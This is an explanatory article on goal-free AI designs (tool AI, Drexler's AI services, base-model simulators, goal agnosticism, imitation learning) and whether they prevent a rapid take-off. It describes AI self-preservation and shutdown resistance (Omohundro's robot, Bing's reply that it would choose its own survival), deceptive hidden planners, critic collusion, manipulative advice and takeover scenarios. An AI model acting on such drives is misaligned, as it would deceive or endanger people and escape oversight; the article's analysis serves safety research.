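# Goal-free AI designs and the risk of a rapid take-off

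## What goal-directed AI and rapid take-off mean, and how one was thought to cause the other

Goal-free AI designs are proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) that answers questions, makes predictions or carries out single requests, and has no lasting objective of its own. Supporters prefer these designs to AI that pursues goals for several reasons, one of which is that they might avoid a rapid take-off. In a rapid take-off, which some writers have expected since the 1960s, a machine of roughly human ability improves itself, uses the improvement to improve itself again, and soon far surpasses human ability. Later writers argued that the machine would have a motive to do this, because greater intelligence would help it reach its goals, whatever those were. If that motive starts the process, a machine without goals should never start it.

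### Goals, affordances and agents

A goal-directed system favours some outcomes in the world over others and chooses its outputs to bring them about. A chess engine, the usual example, compares possible moves and plays the ones that make a win more likely. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its individual moves, because they would have had to play chess at least as well as it did. But they could predict that the game would end in a position their program labelled as a win, even though Kasparov was trying to prevent it.

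A plain classifier has no counterpart to winning. For example, a spam filter might give each message a probability of being spam. In a common training method, its score on each example is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If a fraction p of messages of a certain kind are spam, and the filter gives all of them the probability q, its average score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). This is highest when q = p, so the filter does best by reporting the actual frequency. If the designers count every spam message twice, the score is highest when q = 2p/(1 + p). For a kind of message that is spam 20% of the time, the filter then learns to report 33%.

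In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) test for goals by asking whether a system prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. They count the evenly scored classifier as free of goals and the double-weighted one as having a preference. Goal-directedness comes in degrees on their account, and the double-weighted classifier has very little of it, since it makes no plans and outputs only a number. They work at LawZero, a research organisation that is developing a predictor without goals.

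Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. An agent combines affordances and goal-directedness with intelligence, by which Fornasiere and colleagues mean learning, memory and reasoning. They argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. Without affordances, even a highly intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect the world. If it has many affordances but no goals, it has no reason to use them in any particular direction, although a person's instructions may provide one.

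### Take-off and its speeds

Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A slow take-off lasts years or decades, while a rapid one lasts days to months, which is too short for institutions to respond. Writers set these boundaries differently. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of one chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a slow take-off as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a fast take-off as lasting perhaps days or even hours.

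Others classify take-offs by who is involved as well as by how long they last. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) contrasts a "hard" take-off, in which one computer or set of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own, with a "soft" one, in which AI changes all of society more gradually. It treats the soft kind as more likely, partly because nearly all past AI advances had come in small steps, and partly because a machine improving itself into a world power would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people.

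Speed matters for safety mainly because it determines whether people can correct their mistakes. CeSIA points out that in a slow take-off, developers who find a fault in their safety methods can fix it before the systems become much more powerful, and governments and companies have time to coordinate. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a small-scale case of machines doing harm before a supervisor could react. Yudkowsky expects that if AI improves itself fast enough, plans that rely on people noticing and restraining bad behaviour will probably fail in the long run. The preferences of the first strongly self-improving system could then determine most of what happens afterwards.

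An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. The classic argument is about this loop, but a take-off could be rapid for other reasons. For example, Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a conceptual breakthrough that lets human-level AI run on far less hardware, so that the number of such AIs suddenly multiplies.

### The argument from goals to self-improvement

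Several authors built the argument over about fifty years. Put together, it has five premises.

1. A capable AI system has a final goal, meaning an outcome that it pursues for its own sake.
2. More intelligence would help the system reach almost any final goal.
3. The system therefore improves itself, by changing its software or hardware or by building a successor.
4. Each improvement makes the next one easier to achieve.
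5. The process soon runs faster than people can respond to it.

Goal-free designs are meant to remove premise 1. Without premise 1, premise 2 gives the system no reason to act, and premise 3 does not follow.

The argument that an AI with goals would improve itself comes mainly from the AI researcher Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses the word "drive" for a tendency that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains the reasoning with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More efficient algorithms or faster learning would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to make such changes. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, because that would end the games. Extra energy and matter would be useful too. Its designers would not have to program in a goal of surviving or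 growing. Omohundro did not expect prohibitions to work either, because a robot with a built-in revulsion against altering its own code might build a separate program to do the improved computation for it.

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world", whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers. The argument therefore applies to a pure predictor only if the predictor has a goal, which defenders of goal-free designs deny.

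Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same subgoals, including survival, resources, better technology and greater intelligence. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a use for all of these. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Together, the theses imply that a very intelligent machine cannot be assumed to have a harmless goal, and that even a harmless-sounding goal can lead to dangerous subgoals.

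Sotala and Yampolskiy write in their survey of this literature that systems following rational economic theory will try to improve themselves, perhaps rapidly, even if their designers never intended it. Bostrom was more guarded, noting that intelligence takes time, effort and storage, and that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He gives cognitive enhancement a "very high" value only when the agent's goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

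An agent with a modest goal may still keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but if testing has no downside for the agent and no other action serves the goal better, it has no reason to stop. Limiting the size of a task therefore does not remove the motive to use more resources unless the design also penalises further effort or ends the task.

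Omohundro also argued that a loose set of preferences would develop into a definite goal over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy. A self-improving system would look for such inconsistencies in itself and remove them, unless that took too many resources, until it behaved much like the rational agent of economics, which ranks all outcomes on a single scale. Bostrom thinks the pressure to be consistent is weaker than it looks, because an agent that expects to meet nobody able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. Removing inconsistencies can also only sharpen preferences that a system already has, and does not explain how the system got them.

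### How improvement could feed on itself

The fourth premise is older than the others. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to far surpass every human intellectual activity would also surpass people at designing machines. It could design better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good called it the last invention that people need ever make. Yudkowsky quotes this paragraph, the paper's best known. A longer quotation in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

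Bostrom's 2014 book expressed the idea as an equation, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into raising it, and R is how hard it is to raise. If human engineers supply a constant O and R is also constant, I grows linearly. After a point Bostrom calls the "crossover", most further improvement comes from the system's own work, so O grows with I. If O = cI for some constant c and R stays constant, I grows exponentially, as I(t) = I₀e^(ct/R). Growth is even faster if R falls, but only linear if R rises in proportion to I.

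So a great deal depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he warns that uranium proves nothing about minds. The reaction's growth depended on k, roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At k = 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicist Enrico Fermi to watch it rise and shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

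For AI, k is the return on using intelligence to make more intelligence. Below 1, the process fizzles out. Slightly above 1, the economy speeds up, but slowly enough to give people some chance to react. Far above 1, there is an explosion, as Yudkowsky expects. A design that holds a system back is useful as a brake only if k could be high. As Yudkowsky notes, there is little point in building an AI that prefers not to improve quickly if no AI could improve quickly.

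*Superintelligence 6* breaks Bostrom's case for a fairly fast take-off into ten steps, but finds it unconvincing. The doubtful part is how a project reaches crossover. Suppose that Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and that its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement would save them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Most products speed up their own development about that little. None of the ten steps mentions a final goal. The equation includes all the effort that goes into improving AI, regardless of whether it comes from a company or from a machine with its own motives.

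### Three meanings of "no goal"

The phrase "an AI with no goal" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects how much of the argument a given design escapes.

In its weakest sense, "goal-free" may mean that the programmers wrote no objective into the code. Omohundro already allowed that the first advanced systems might have goals that were only implicit in an algorithm. A neural network that has learned to win at chess, for example, steers towards wins even if no line of the finished program refers to winning.

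It may mean that the system learned no preference in training, so its outputs don't favour one state of the world over another. The evenly scored spam filter meets this standard, but the double-weighted one does not. Fornasiere and colleagues aim to meet it, and they say the difficulty is that training could give a system new goals.

Or it may mean that the system has no lasting aim across requests. Such a system can work hard towards whatever a user asks for and then carry nothing over to the next task. An ordinary chess engine, for example, plays to win each game but does nothing between games to make itself a better player.

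The motive for self-improvement depends most on having a lasting aim. Omohundro's robot gains from better algorithms because it can use them in all its future games, and Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a final goal that extends some way into the future. A system whose aim ends with each request has little time for the benefits of improving itself to outweigh the effort. Short-lived aims offer less protection when a single request takes weeks of work, because the system can then have a reason to improve itself during the task.

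Whether goal-free designs would prevent a rapid take-off depends on whether a take-off requires a system with goals, and whether a capable system can remain without them. Good required only that the machine be able to design better machines, and a company that uses AI to do AI research might sustain the cycle of improvement with its own motives rather than the machine's. Training might produce goals without anyone asking for them, and people can also add them on purpose. Yudkowsky describes how someone could do so by taking a system that can correctly answer how many paperclips each possible action would lead to, and connecting its answers to machinery that acts on them.

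## AI as tools and services that carry out bounded requests

Most software already works out answers without acting on them. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) proposed building advanced AI the same way and called the result "tool AI". Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the essay as a critical assessment of the Singularity Institute, the research charity where Yudkowsky worked.

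### Tool AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action, A, would most increase some quantity P, given a set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool displays A along with its likely effects and other high-scoring options. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can choose whether the system carries out the action or displays it. For example, Watson, the IBM computer that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, could simply have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each.

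Karnofsky expected tools to be much safer than agents. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but it would have no reason to trick anyone. It would also treat its existing data as fixed. If more data would improve the answer, it could suggest collecting some and leave the decision to a person.

Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Developers could use a tool to help improve AI software, and set the process to stop after a certain number of rounds or at a certain level of ability. The process might be powerful, but it would end, and its product would be another tool. He therefore rejected the idea that self-improving AI has to be an agent.

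Yudkowsky replied the same year, conceding that a tool might turn out to be the best design but arguing that it would leave most of the hard problems unsolved. One of them is choosing P. For a route planner, P can be little more than travel time, but a request such as "cure my disease" requires a criterion that matches what the person wants, and somebody has to write or train it.

The program also cannot score every possible plan, so its answer depends on how it searches. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position, and they had to invent new algorithms to do it. A planner that outdid people on problems like this would have to do original computer science and write its own code, which Google Maps does not do.

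A person then has to judge the plan. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move was a tree of billions of possible continuations, too many for a person to check. Yudkowsky wrote that if a planner recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people could not verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers might reward explanations that people understand and that prove accurate, but an explanation can also affect what its reader does. In one of his examples, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

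Karnofsky answered that developers had often made unfamiliar computations usable through good interfaces, as they had with Google Maps. Yudkowsky thought a route planner was too simple an example to generalize from. He pointed out that the winning entry in a contest to predict Netflix users' film ratings blended 107 algorithms and was far harder to interpret.

None of Yudkowsky's objections implies that the tool would have a motive to improve itself or gather power, but they do show that Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting is less clear than it looks. The display is just a report if P measures only the quality of a plan. But if P also counts what happens after somebody reads the display, displaying a plan is an action that the program chooses for its effects.

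In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler suggests a way to separate advice from persuasion. He distinguishes an adviser that aims for good results from one that aims to give advice that would produce good results if the client followed it. Suppose that plan X would be worth 10 to the client, who has a 50% chance of accepting it, and that plan Y would be worth 6 and the client would certainly accept it. A rejected plan is worth nothing. The first adviser expects 5 from X and 6 from Y, so it recommends Y, but it could do better by exaggerating the benefits of X until the client agreed. The second adviser scores X at 10 and Y at 6 however likely the client is to accept them, so it recommends X and gains nothing by persuasion.

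Drexler would also have advisers offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, because people can rarely reduce what they want to one number. His method does not guard against a plan that meets the wording of a request but does harm in some other way. Such a plan could still score 10, so avoiding it depends on how well the system assesses its options.

### How AI services are built

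Drexler's main proposal is to model advanced AI as a collection of services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The collection as a whole is general because it includes services that develop new services, so no single system has to be able to do everything. The classic argument for a rapid take-off instead assumes a single, generally intelligent machine that improves itself.

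The model separates development from application. A person learns and works with the same brain, but an AI developer can train a system and then release a finished version that does not change while people use it. Self-driving cars are Drexler's main example. The cars send records of their driving to a central developer, which uses them to train a better version, tests it and installs it in every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and they share the cost of training. A car that learned only from its own driving could not compete. Developers therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to leave self-modification out of their products.

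AI research can work the same way. A service that designs neural networks does not need to redesign itself, because another service can build its replacement, which developers test before they use it. This lets stable systems build other stable systems. Drexler's model therefore does not need a self-improving agent, but it does not rule out very fast progress, because he thinks this kind of research automation is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion.

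Drexler's model of AI as services leaves room for agents. A self-driving car acts in the world, and people will want other systems that do. He treats agents as one kind of product among many, preferably with stable abilities and limited tasks. He sees little practical reason to build a single agent with open-ended goals, because a full range of services could already do anything useful that such an agent could.

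### Translation and engineering design

A system can have broad knowledge and still do only one task. A translation program only converts text from one language to another, but doing this well requires knowledge of many subjects, since a text may refer to sport, chemistry or people's motives. Drexler describes a Google system that learned to translate in both directions between 12 pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), no more than Google had used for a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network whatever their language, so the system had apparently learned to represent meaning somewhat independently of language.

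More knowledge of psychology or history would improve an AI system's translations, but it would not give the system a second task, because training rewards only the quality of each translation. If training also penalises wasted computation, it discourages computation that doesn't help with the translation.

Designing a machine is closer to the work that worries critics, because it requires an AI to model the physical world in detail, make plans and discuss them with people. Drexler points out that these are the abilities that make a superintelligent agent dangerous. In response, he proposes dividing the work as engineering firms do.

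Suppose an airline wants a lighter wing. One service discusses the request with the airline's engineers and turns their words and sketches into an informal description. Another turns the description into a formal specification of loads, materials and costs, and sends back questions where the requirements conflict. A third proposes designs. Others simulate each design and score it against the specification, and the process repeats until some designs score well. A library stores these for later projects. Separate critics then look for faults in the leading designs and compare them with competing proposals, and people decide which wing to build, if any.

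None of these services has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. For example, the service that proposes wings succeeds if its designs score well in simulation, whether or not anybody builds them. The people involved do slow the process, but the project exists to give them what they want, so it cannot succeed without finding out what that is.

Drexler proposes using AI critics because people cannot check a superhuman plan for themselves. An untrustworthy service could mislead people only if every critic that noticed the deception went along with it. Drexler argues that developers can make such collusion very difficult by using many critics with different training and information, and by giving them no memory of earlier cases in which they might have learned to cooperate. This works against deliberate deception, but critics that learned from similar data could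 still miss the same unintentional mistake.

### Why bounded tasks weaken instrumental convergence

According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, subgoals such as survival and acquiring more resources are useful for a wide range of final goals, but Drexler stresses that this range does not include all goals. These subgoals are useful to an agent whose goals concern the future. A translation system that has one second to return a sentence has no use for hardware that would take a week to acquire, and nothing that happens after it returns the sentence counts towards its task. Making the system more intelligent would not change this, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows great intelligence to be combined with very small goals.

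A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might turn all the resources it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal of playing "the best possible game" sets no limit on effort. Bostrom's paperclip maker has the same fault, because nothing limits how often it checks that it has made exactly 32 paperclips.

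Drexler's tasks therefore have limits on time and resources as well as subject, and the measure of success subtracts a penalty for computation and unwanted side effects. Suppose that the paperclip maker starts with a 10% doubt about its count, that each check halves the doubt, and that the penalty for each check equals the value of removing 0.1 percentage points of doubt. The machine makes the sixth check, which removes about 0.16 points, but stops before the seventh, which would remove only about 0.08.

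When a system is penalised for using resources, better optimisation can make it safer by removing abilities the task does not need. Drexler compares this with vehicle design, where a racing car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record.

The argument is strongest for short tasks with small budgets. If a single system had a year and a large budget to design an aircraft, it might well benefit from first acquiring more computers or improving its own software. Much of the protection in Drexler's model therefore comes from dividing large projects into small tasks, each with its own limits. The measure of cost must also include every resource the system uses. If it counts only the computers the owner provides, the system could treat anyone else's as free.

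### Specialists that know little and remember nothing

Drexler had earlier proposed limiting what systems know as well as what they do. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) assumes that AI is on the verge of rapid self-improvement and that people are determined to use it, even though nobody understands how it works inside or has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. The proposal is meant to let people use the technology safely while they work on that problem.

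The letters MDL stand for "minimum description length", the length of the shortest description of something. The method has four steps.

1. Developers have the AI rewrite an AI system to be as small as possible, on the condition that the result can still learn any subject. Facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so the smallest versions leave them out.
2. Developers teach copies of this nearly empty learner one speciality each, and keep a record of everything they teach.
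3. They shrink each specialist again, which can remove its ability to learn anything further.
4. They start every task from the same saved copy, so that nothing a specialist picks up in one task carries over to the next.

Infants show that the first step is possible in principle, since they can learn any language but know none at birth. The missing knowledge is also hard to recover by reasoning alone. For example, a system that has never encountered language cannot work out whether its users speak Chinese or English. Developers could therefore build a system that is brilliant at designing hypersonic aircraft but knows nothing about language or politics, which would leave it poorly equipped to manipulate anyone.

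The method has weaknesses, several of which Drexler points out. It is often hard to judge what a very intelligent system could infer from a sample of everyday knowledge. The method also assumes that AI becomes able to improve itself before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can return to an earlier, harmless version and proceed differently. If the AI already had plans of its own, it might try to hide them in the smaller system. Drexler replies that the rewriting process could discard needlessly complex structures without anyone having to understand them.

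Useful work usually requires several specialized AI services, and these can form a dangerous system even if each is safe on its own. Drexler notes that designing a circuit and planning a strategy both consist of finding means to an end and lie on a continuum.

### What general-purpose models changed

The 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Four years later, Drexler reviewed his arguments in light of how such models had developed. He thought his general account of AI development had held up well, but conceded that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

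One of his arguments against general agents had been that fitting every ability into one system would be harder than developing the abilities separately, and would bring no compensating advantage. Language models showed how one system could have very broad abilities, which in his view undercut the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though AI services made them less valuable. A language model could play the part of an agent with dangerous goals if someone prompted it to.

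Drexler replied that general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers can adapt a general model to one job with further training or written instructions, which is cheaper than starting from scratch. He also noted that language models had acquired broad knowledge of the world with little or no learning from acting in it.

The concession weakens some parts of Drexler's case more than others. The 2015 method relied on the AI's ignorance, but a model that has read a large part of the internet already knows about language, politics and people. Critics are also less independent if they are all copies of one model, although Drexler thought that different training and prompts could make them diverse enough. The argument from bounded tasks holds up better, because developers can still give a general model one request at a time, limit its computation and erase its memory afterwards. But these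 limits now come from how people choose to run the model rather than from what it can do.

### When a system of services behaves as an agent

Limits on each service do not guarantee limits on the whole collection. Drexler accepts that the subgoals in Bostrom's thesis reappear in the collection. Companies keep useful programs running and scrap the others, so the programs that last tend not to disrupt their own operation. Security services protect software from tampering. Research services make AI more capable, and successful services earn money that pays for more hardware. Drexler calls these tendencies "tropisms", a biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. The world economy already shows all of them, and he thinks this does not mean the economy has a will.

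He also rejects the idea that a group of rational systems must act as one rational agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each make the choice that is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A single agent that cared about both players' interests would not choose that result. Services can likewise have opposed tasks, as when one proposes a design and another looks for flaws in it.

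A system of services need not be an agent, but some systems could be. Rivalry between services keeps them from acting as a single agent only while they have different measures of success. If developers trained a whole network of services together and rewarded all of them for the same final result, much of the rivalry would disappear. A service that coordinates the others also poses a risk. It needs a broad understanding of the world to combine them for unfamiliar tasks, and if it developed a lasting goal, it could use all their abilities to pursue it.

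In Drexler's example of how badly this could go, somebody gives an AI system full access to the internet, including other AI services, and trains it to increase the flow of money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make sure they do. Each service it used might have carried out a single limited request.

Drexler concludes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. Researchers would need to study how to design collections of services that remain stable and transparent, and how agent-like behaviour could emerge in them without anyone intending it. He expects particular difficulty with adaptive systems deliberately built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

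## Prompted language models as predictors with no goal of their own

Drexler conceded that someone could prompt a language model to play an agent with dangerous goals. With a different prompt, the same model would play a harmless agent or continue a weather report. Some writers conclude that the model itself has no goal, and that any goal in its output comes from the prompt. They mean base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions or earn rewards. They expect safety to come from how the model was trained, whereas Drexler's services rely on limits on each task.

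### How a base model learns to predict

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a base model as a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | context), where the context is the text so far. The network takes a context and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, ordinary software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again.

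Training uses documents that people have already written. At each position, the network predicts the next token and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Like the spam filter, the network does best by matching the real frequencies.

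The documents do not change in response to the predictions. Whatever the network outputs at one position, its next prediction starts from the author's real words, so it cannot make later predictions easier by steering the text. Suppose two words each follow a certain context half the time, and one of them usually leads to more predictable sentences. If the network gives each word a probability of 50%, its average penalty is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If it instead gives 70% to the word that leads to more predictable sentences and 30% to the other, the penalty rises to 0.78. Its later predictions do not improve, because the author's next words are the same either way.

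*FAQ* (2023), an online essay by a researcher who writes as porby, uses this point to distinguish a system that predicts well from one that has predicting well as a goal. The second kind would have Omohundro's reasons to acquire computing power and improve itself. Ordinary training on text penalises even a small step in that direction, since any bias towards helping later predictions makes the current one worse. The result could differ if developers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher reward, and rewarded the predictor for its total number of correct predictions over a long episode. The predictor could then increase its reward by making its early outputs help its later ones.

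### How the prompt supplies a goal

Developers can turn a base model into a chat program by putting hidden text before the user's message. As Shanahan and colleagues explain, this text usually describes a helpful assistant and includes a sample conversation. The most probable continuation is then the kind of reply such an assistant would write. If the developers describe a rude assistant instead, the replies become rude, although the network's parameters are the same.

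One model can even continue two prompts with opposite aims. porby imagines a predictor trained on games of chess and of antichess, a variant in which players win by losing all their pieces. If the same position comes up in both, with White's queen under attack, the model gives a high probability to moves that save the queen when the prompt records a chess game, and to moves that let Black take it when the prompt records an antichess game.

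Training keeps the two aims separate. If the aim of losing pieces affected how the model predicted ordinary chess, its predictions would be bad, and training would weaken the effect. porby then imagines adding other games, players of every skill level, all human writing, computer programs and data from physical experiments to the training data. A preference that applied in every context would have to fit all of this material, and fewer preferences fit as the material becomes more varied.

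An aim also does not carry over from one conversation to the next. The parameters usually stay fixed after training, so the network's only information about a conversation is the text in its context. A new conversation starts with a new context, unless software saves the old text and adds it to the next prompt.

Even within a conversation, the model may not be simulating one definite character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a person asks a chat program to think of an object without naming it and then asks yes-or-no questions. The program produces answers that fit the earlier ones, without having fixed an object at the start. If the person has it generate the final answer again, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. In the same way, the model's probabilities cover many characters who could have written the conversation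 so far, and each new sentence rules some out. The program could fix one object by writing it down in a private monologue, and a character could record a plan in the same way.

### Simulators and their characters

Shanahan and colleagues call the base model, together with the software that draws tokens from it, a simulator. They credit the idea to Janus, who proposed it on an online forum in 2022. They call the characters in the text "simulacra". A simulacrum can be ambitious or afraid of death in the sense that a character in a novel can be. The simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

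*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the simulator, on this view, to the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without using people for any purpose. In one example, the researchers gave the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David turns out to want the job himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance. To continue a story like this, the model has to represent what both characters want, but it has no stake in which of them gets the job.

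A character produced by a language model may be goal-directed even if the simulator, the process that generates the character, is not. For the argument about self-improvement, whether the simulator has goals matters more at first, because a simulator with a lasting aim could pursue it through every character it produced.

### Goal agnosticism

porby's term for a system of this kind is "goal agnostic", and the definition has two conditions. The system must have no unconditional preferences about the outside world, so that whatever it favours is best described as a rule for which output to give for which input. A random sample of its behaviour must also have only a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable process that pursues goals in the world and resists correction.

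The second condition rules out, for example, a machine that does nothing when its switch is off and, when it is on, runs DevilBot, a program that tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, because its behaviour depends on the switch, but one of its two settings is catastrophic.

A base model is also like a machine with a switch, except that the setting is the entire text of the prompt. porby suggests picturing a switch with 10^500 positions, only one of which produces DevilBot. By "negligible", porby means a probability far below 0.1%, closer to the chance of guessing a passage of text from its hash, a short code computed from the text that does not reveal it.

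These numbers illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them. porby says that small experiments cannot prove that future language models will be goal agnostic, but could provide evidence against it. Goal agnosticism also depends on broad training data. A model trained to predict one particular person in every situation would have that person's preferences about the world, so it would not meet the definition.

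A more practical weakness is that people do not choose prompts at random. The definition sets no minimum on how hard it must be to find the dangerous setting, and porby accepts that a system could meet the definition and still be extremely fragile. The definition does provide a safe starting point. A strong predictor continuing the record of a superhuman player's game would beat people at chess and have no default tendency to do anything else, whereas Minsky's chess machine might take over every resource it could reach. porby gives about a 70% chance that some roughly goal-agnostic design can provide strongly superhuman abilities in a useful way.

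### Cohen and Hutter on imitating people

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) defends a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. An advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well, so it is very unlikely to do this.

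The argument assumes that the training data record human actions, that training rewards only accurate prediction of them, and that the system still imitates people well in situations unlike those in its data. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Nobody has had the chance to seize control of the whole world, so the data cannot show what people would do with that chance, and some might well take it. The argument works better against extinction than against an attempt to seize power, because the claim about extinction depends on what people want rather than on what they have been able to do.

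Most of the paper answers six arguments that an imitator could still become dangerous. The one closest to the argument about self-improvement comes from Yudkowsky, who pointed out in 2008 that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, which more resources would help to achieve, so the part of the system that makes them might try to take over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part finishes its work when the prediction comes out, and that its decisions have never had a visible effect outside the computation. A simple model of the computation alone is therefore enough for it to explain everything its decisions have done. A model that also covered their effects on the outside world would be more complicated and no more useful for prediction.

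Cohen and Hutter think two other arguments confuse human competence with perfect competence. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first. But if the best possible way includes taking over the world to make certain of X, no human in the data has acted like that, and an advanced imitator would learn the difference. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to imitate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that imitating people requires only the kind of planning humans do, and that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. If the system works out which emails would get a computer factory built, something still has to send them. The point about carrying out plans is weaker when users connect the model to an email account.

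Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert a few harmful "mistakes" to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter respond that the same data have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve such beings.

The last of the six adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A planner hidden inside the network might imitate people perfectly during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A fixed connection could do that just as well, so further training should gradually remove the planner. They call this "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how developers build the network.

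Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion to agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, which they consider a serious extinction risk. Their argument also does not address how fast a take-off would be, even though a good imitation of an AI researcher would do AI research.

### Characters with dangerous goals

A model that can continue any writer's text can also continue the words of a dangerous character. A user may ask for such a character on purpose, or a conversation may drift towards one. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chat program threatened some users and told others that it loved them. When asked whether it would choose one user's survival or its own, it reportedly wrote, "I would probably choose my own".

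Shanahan and colleagues trace such replies to the training text. Nearly everyone who writes "I" on the internet has a body and a fear of death, so a model that continues human conversation will sometimes express a wish to survive. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* add a stock character, the AI that attacks people to protect itself.

Omohundro's chess robot protects itself to achieve its goal. A character that a language model imitates may resist being switched off because characters like it usually do, even if survival serves no further goal. Leaving out a final goal, as goal-free designs do, therefore does not remove this behaviour.

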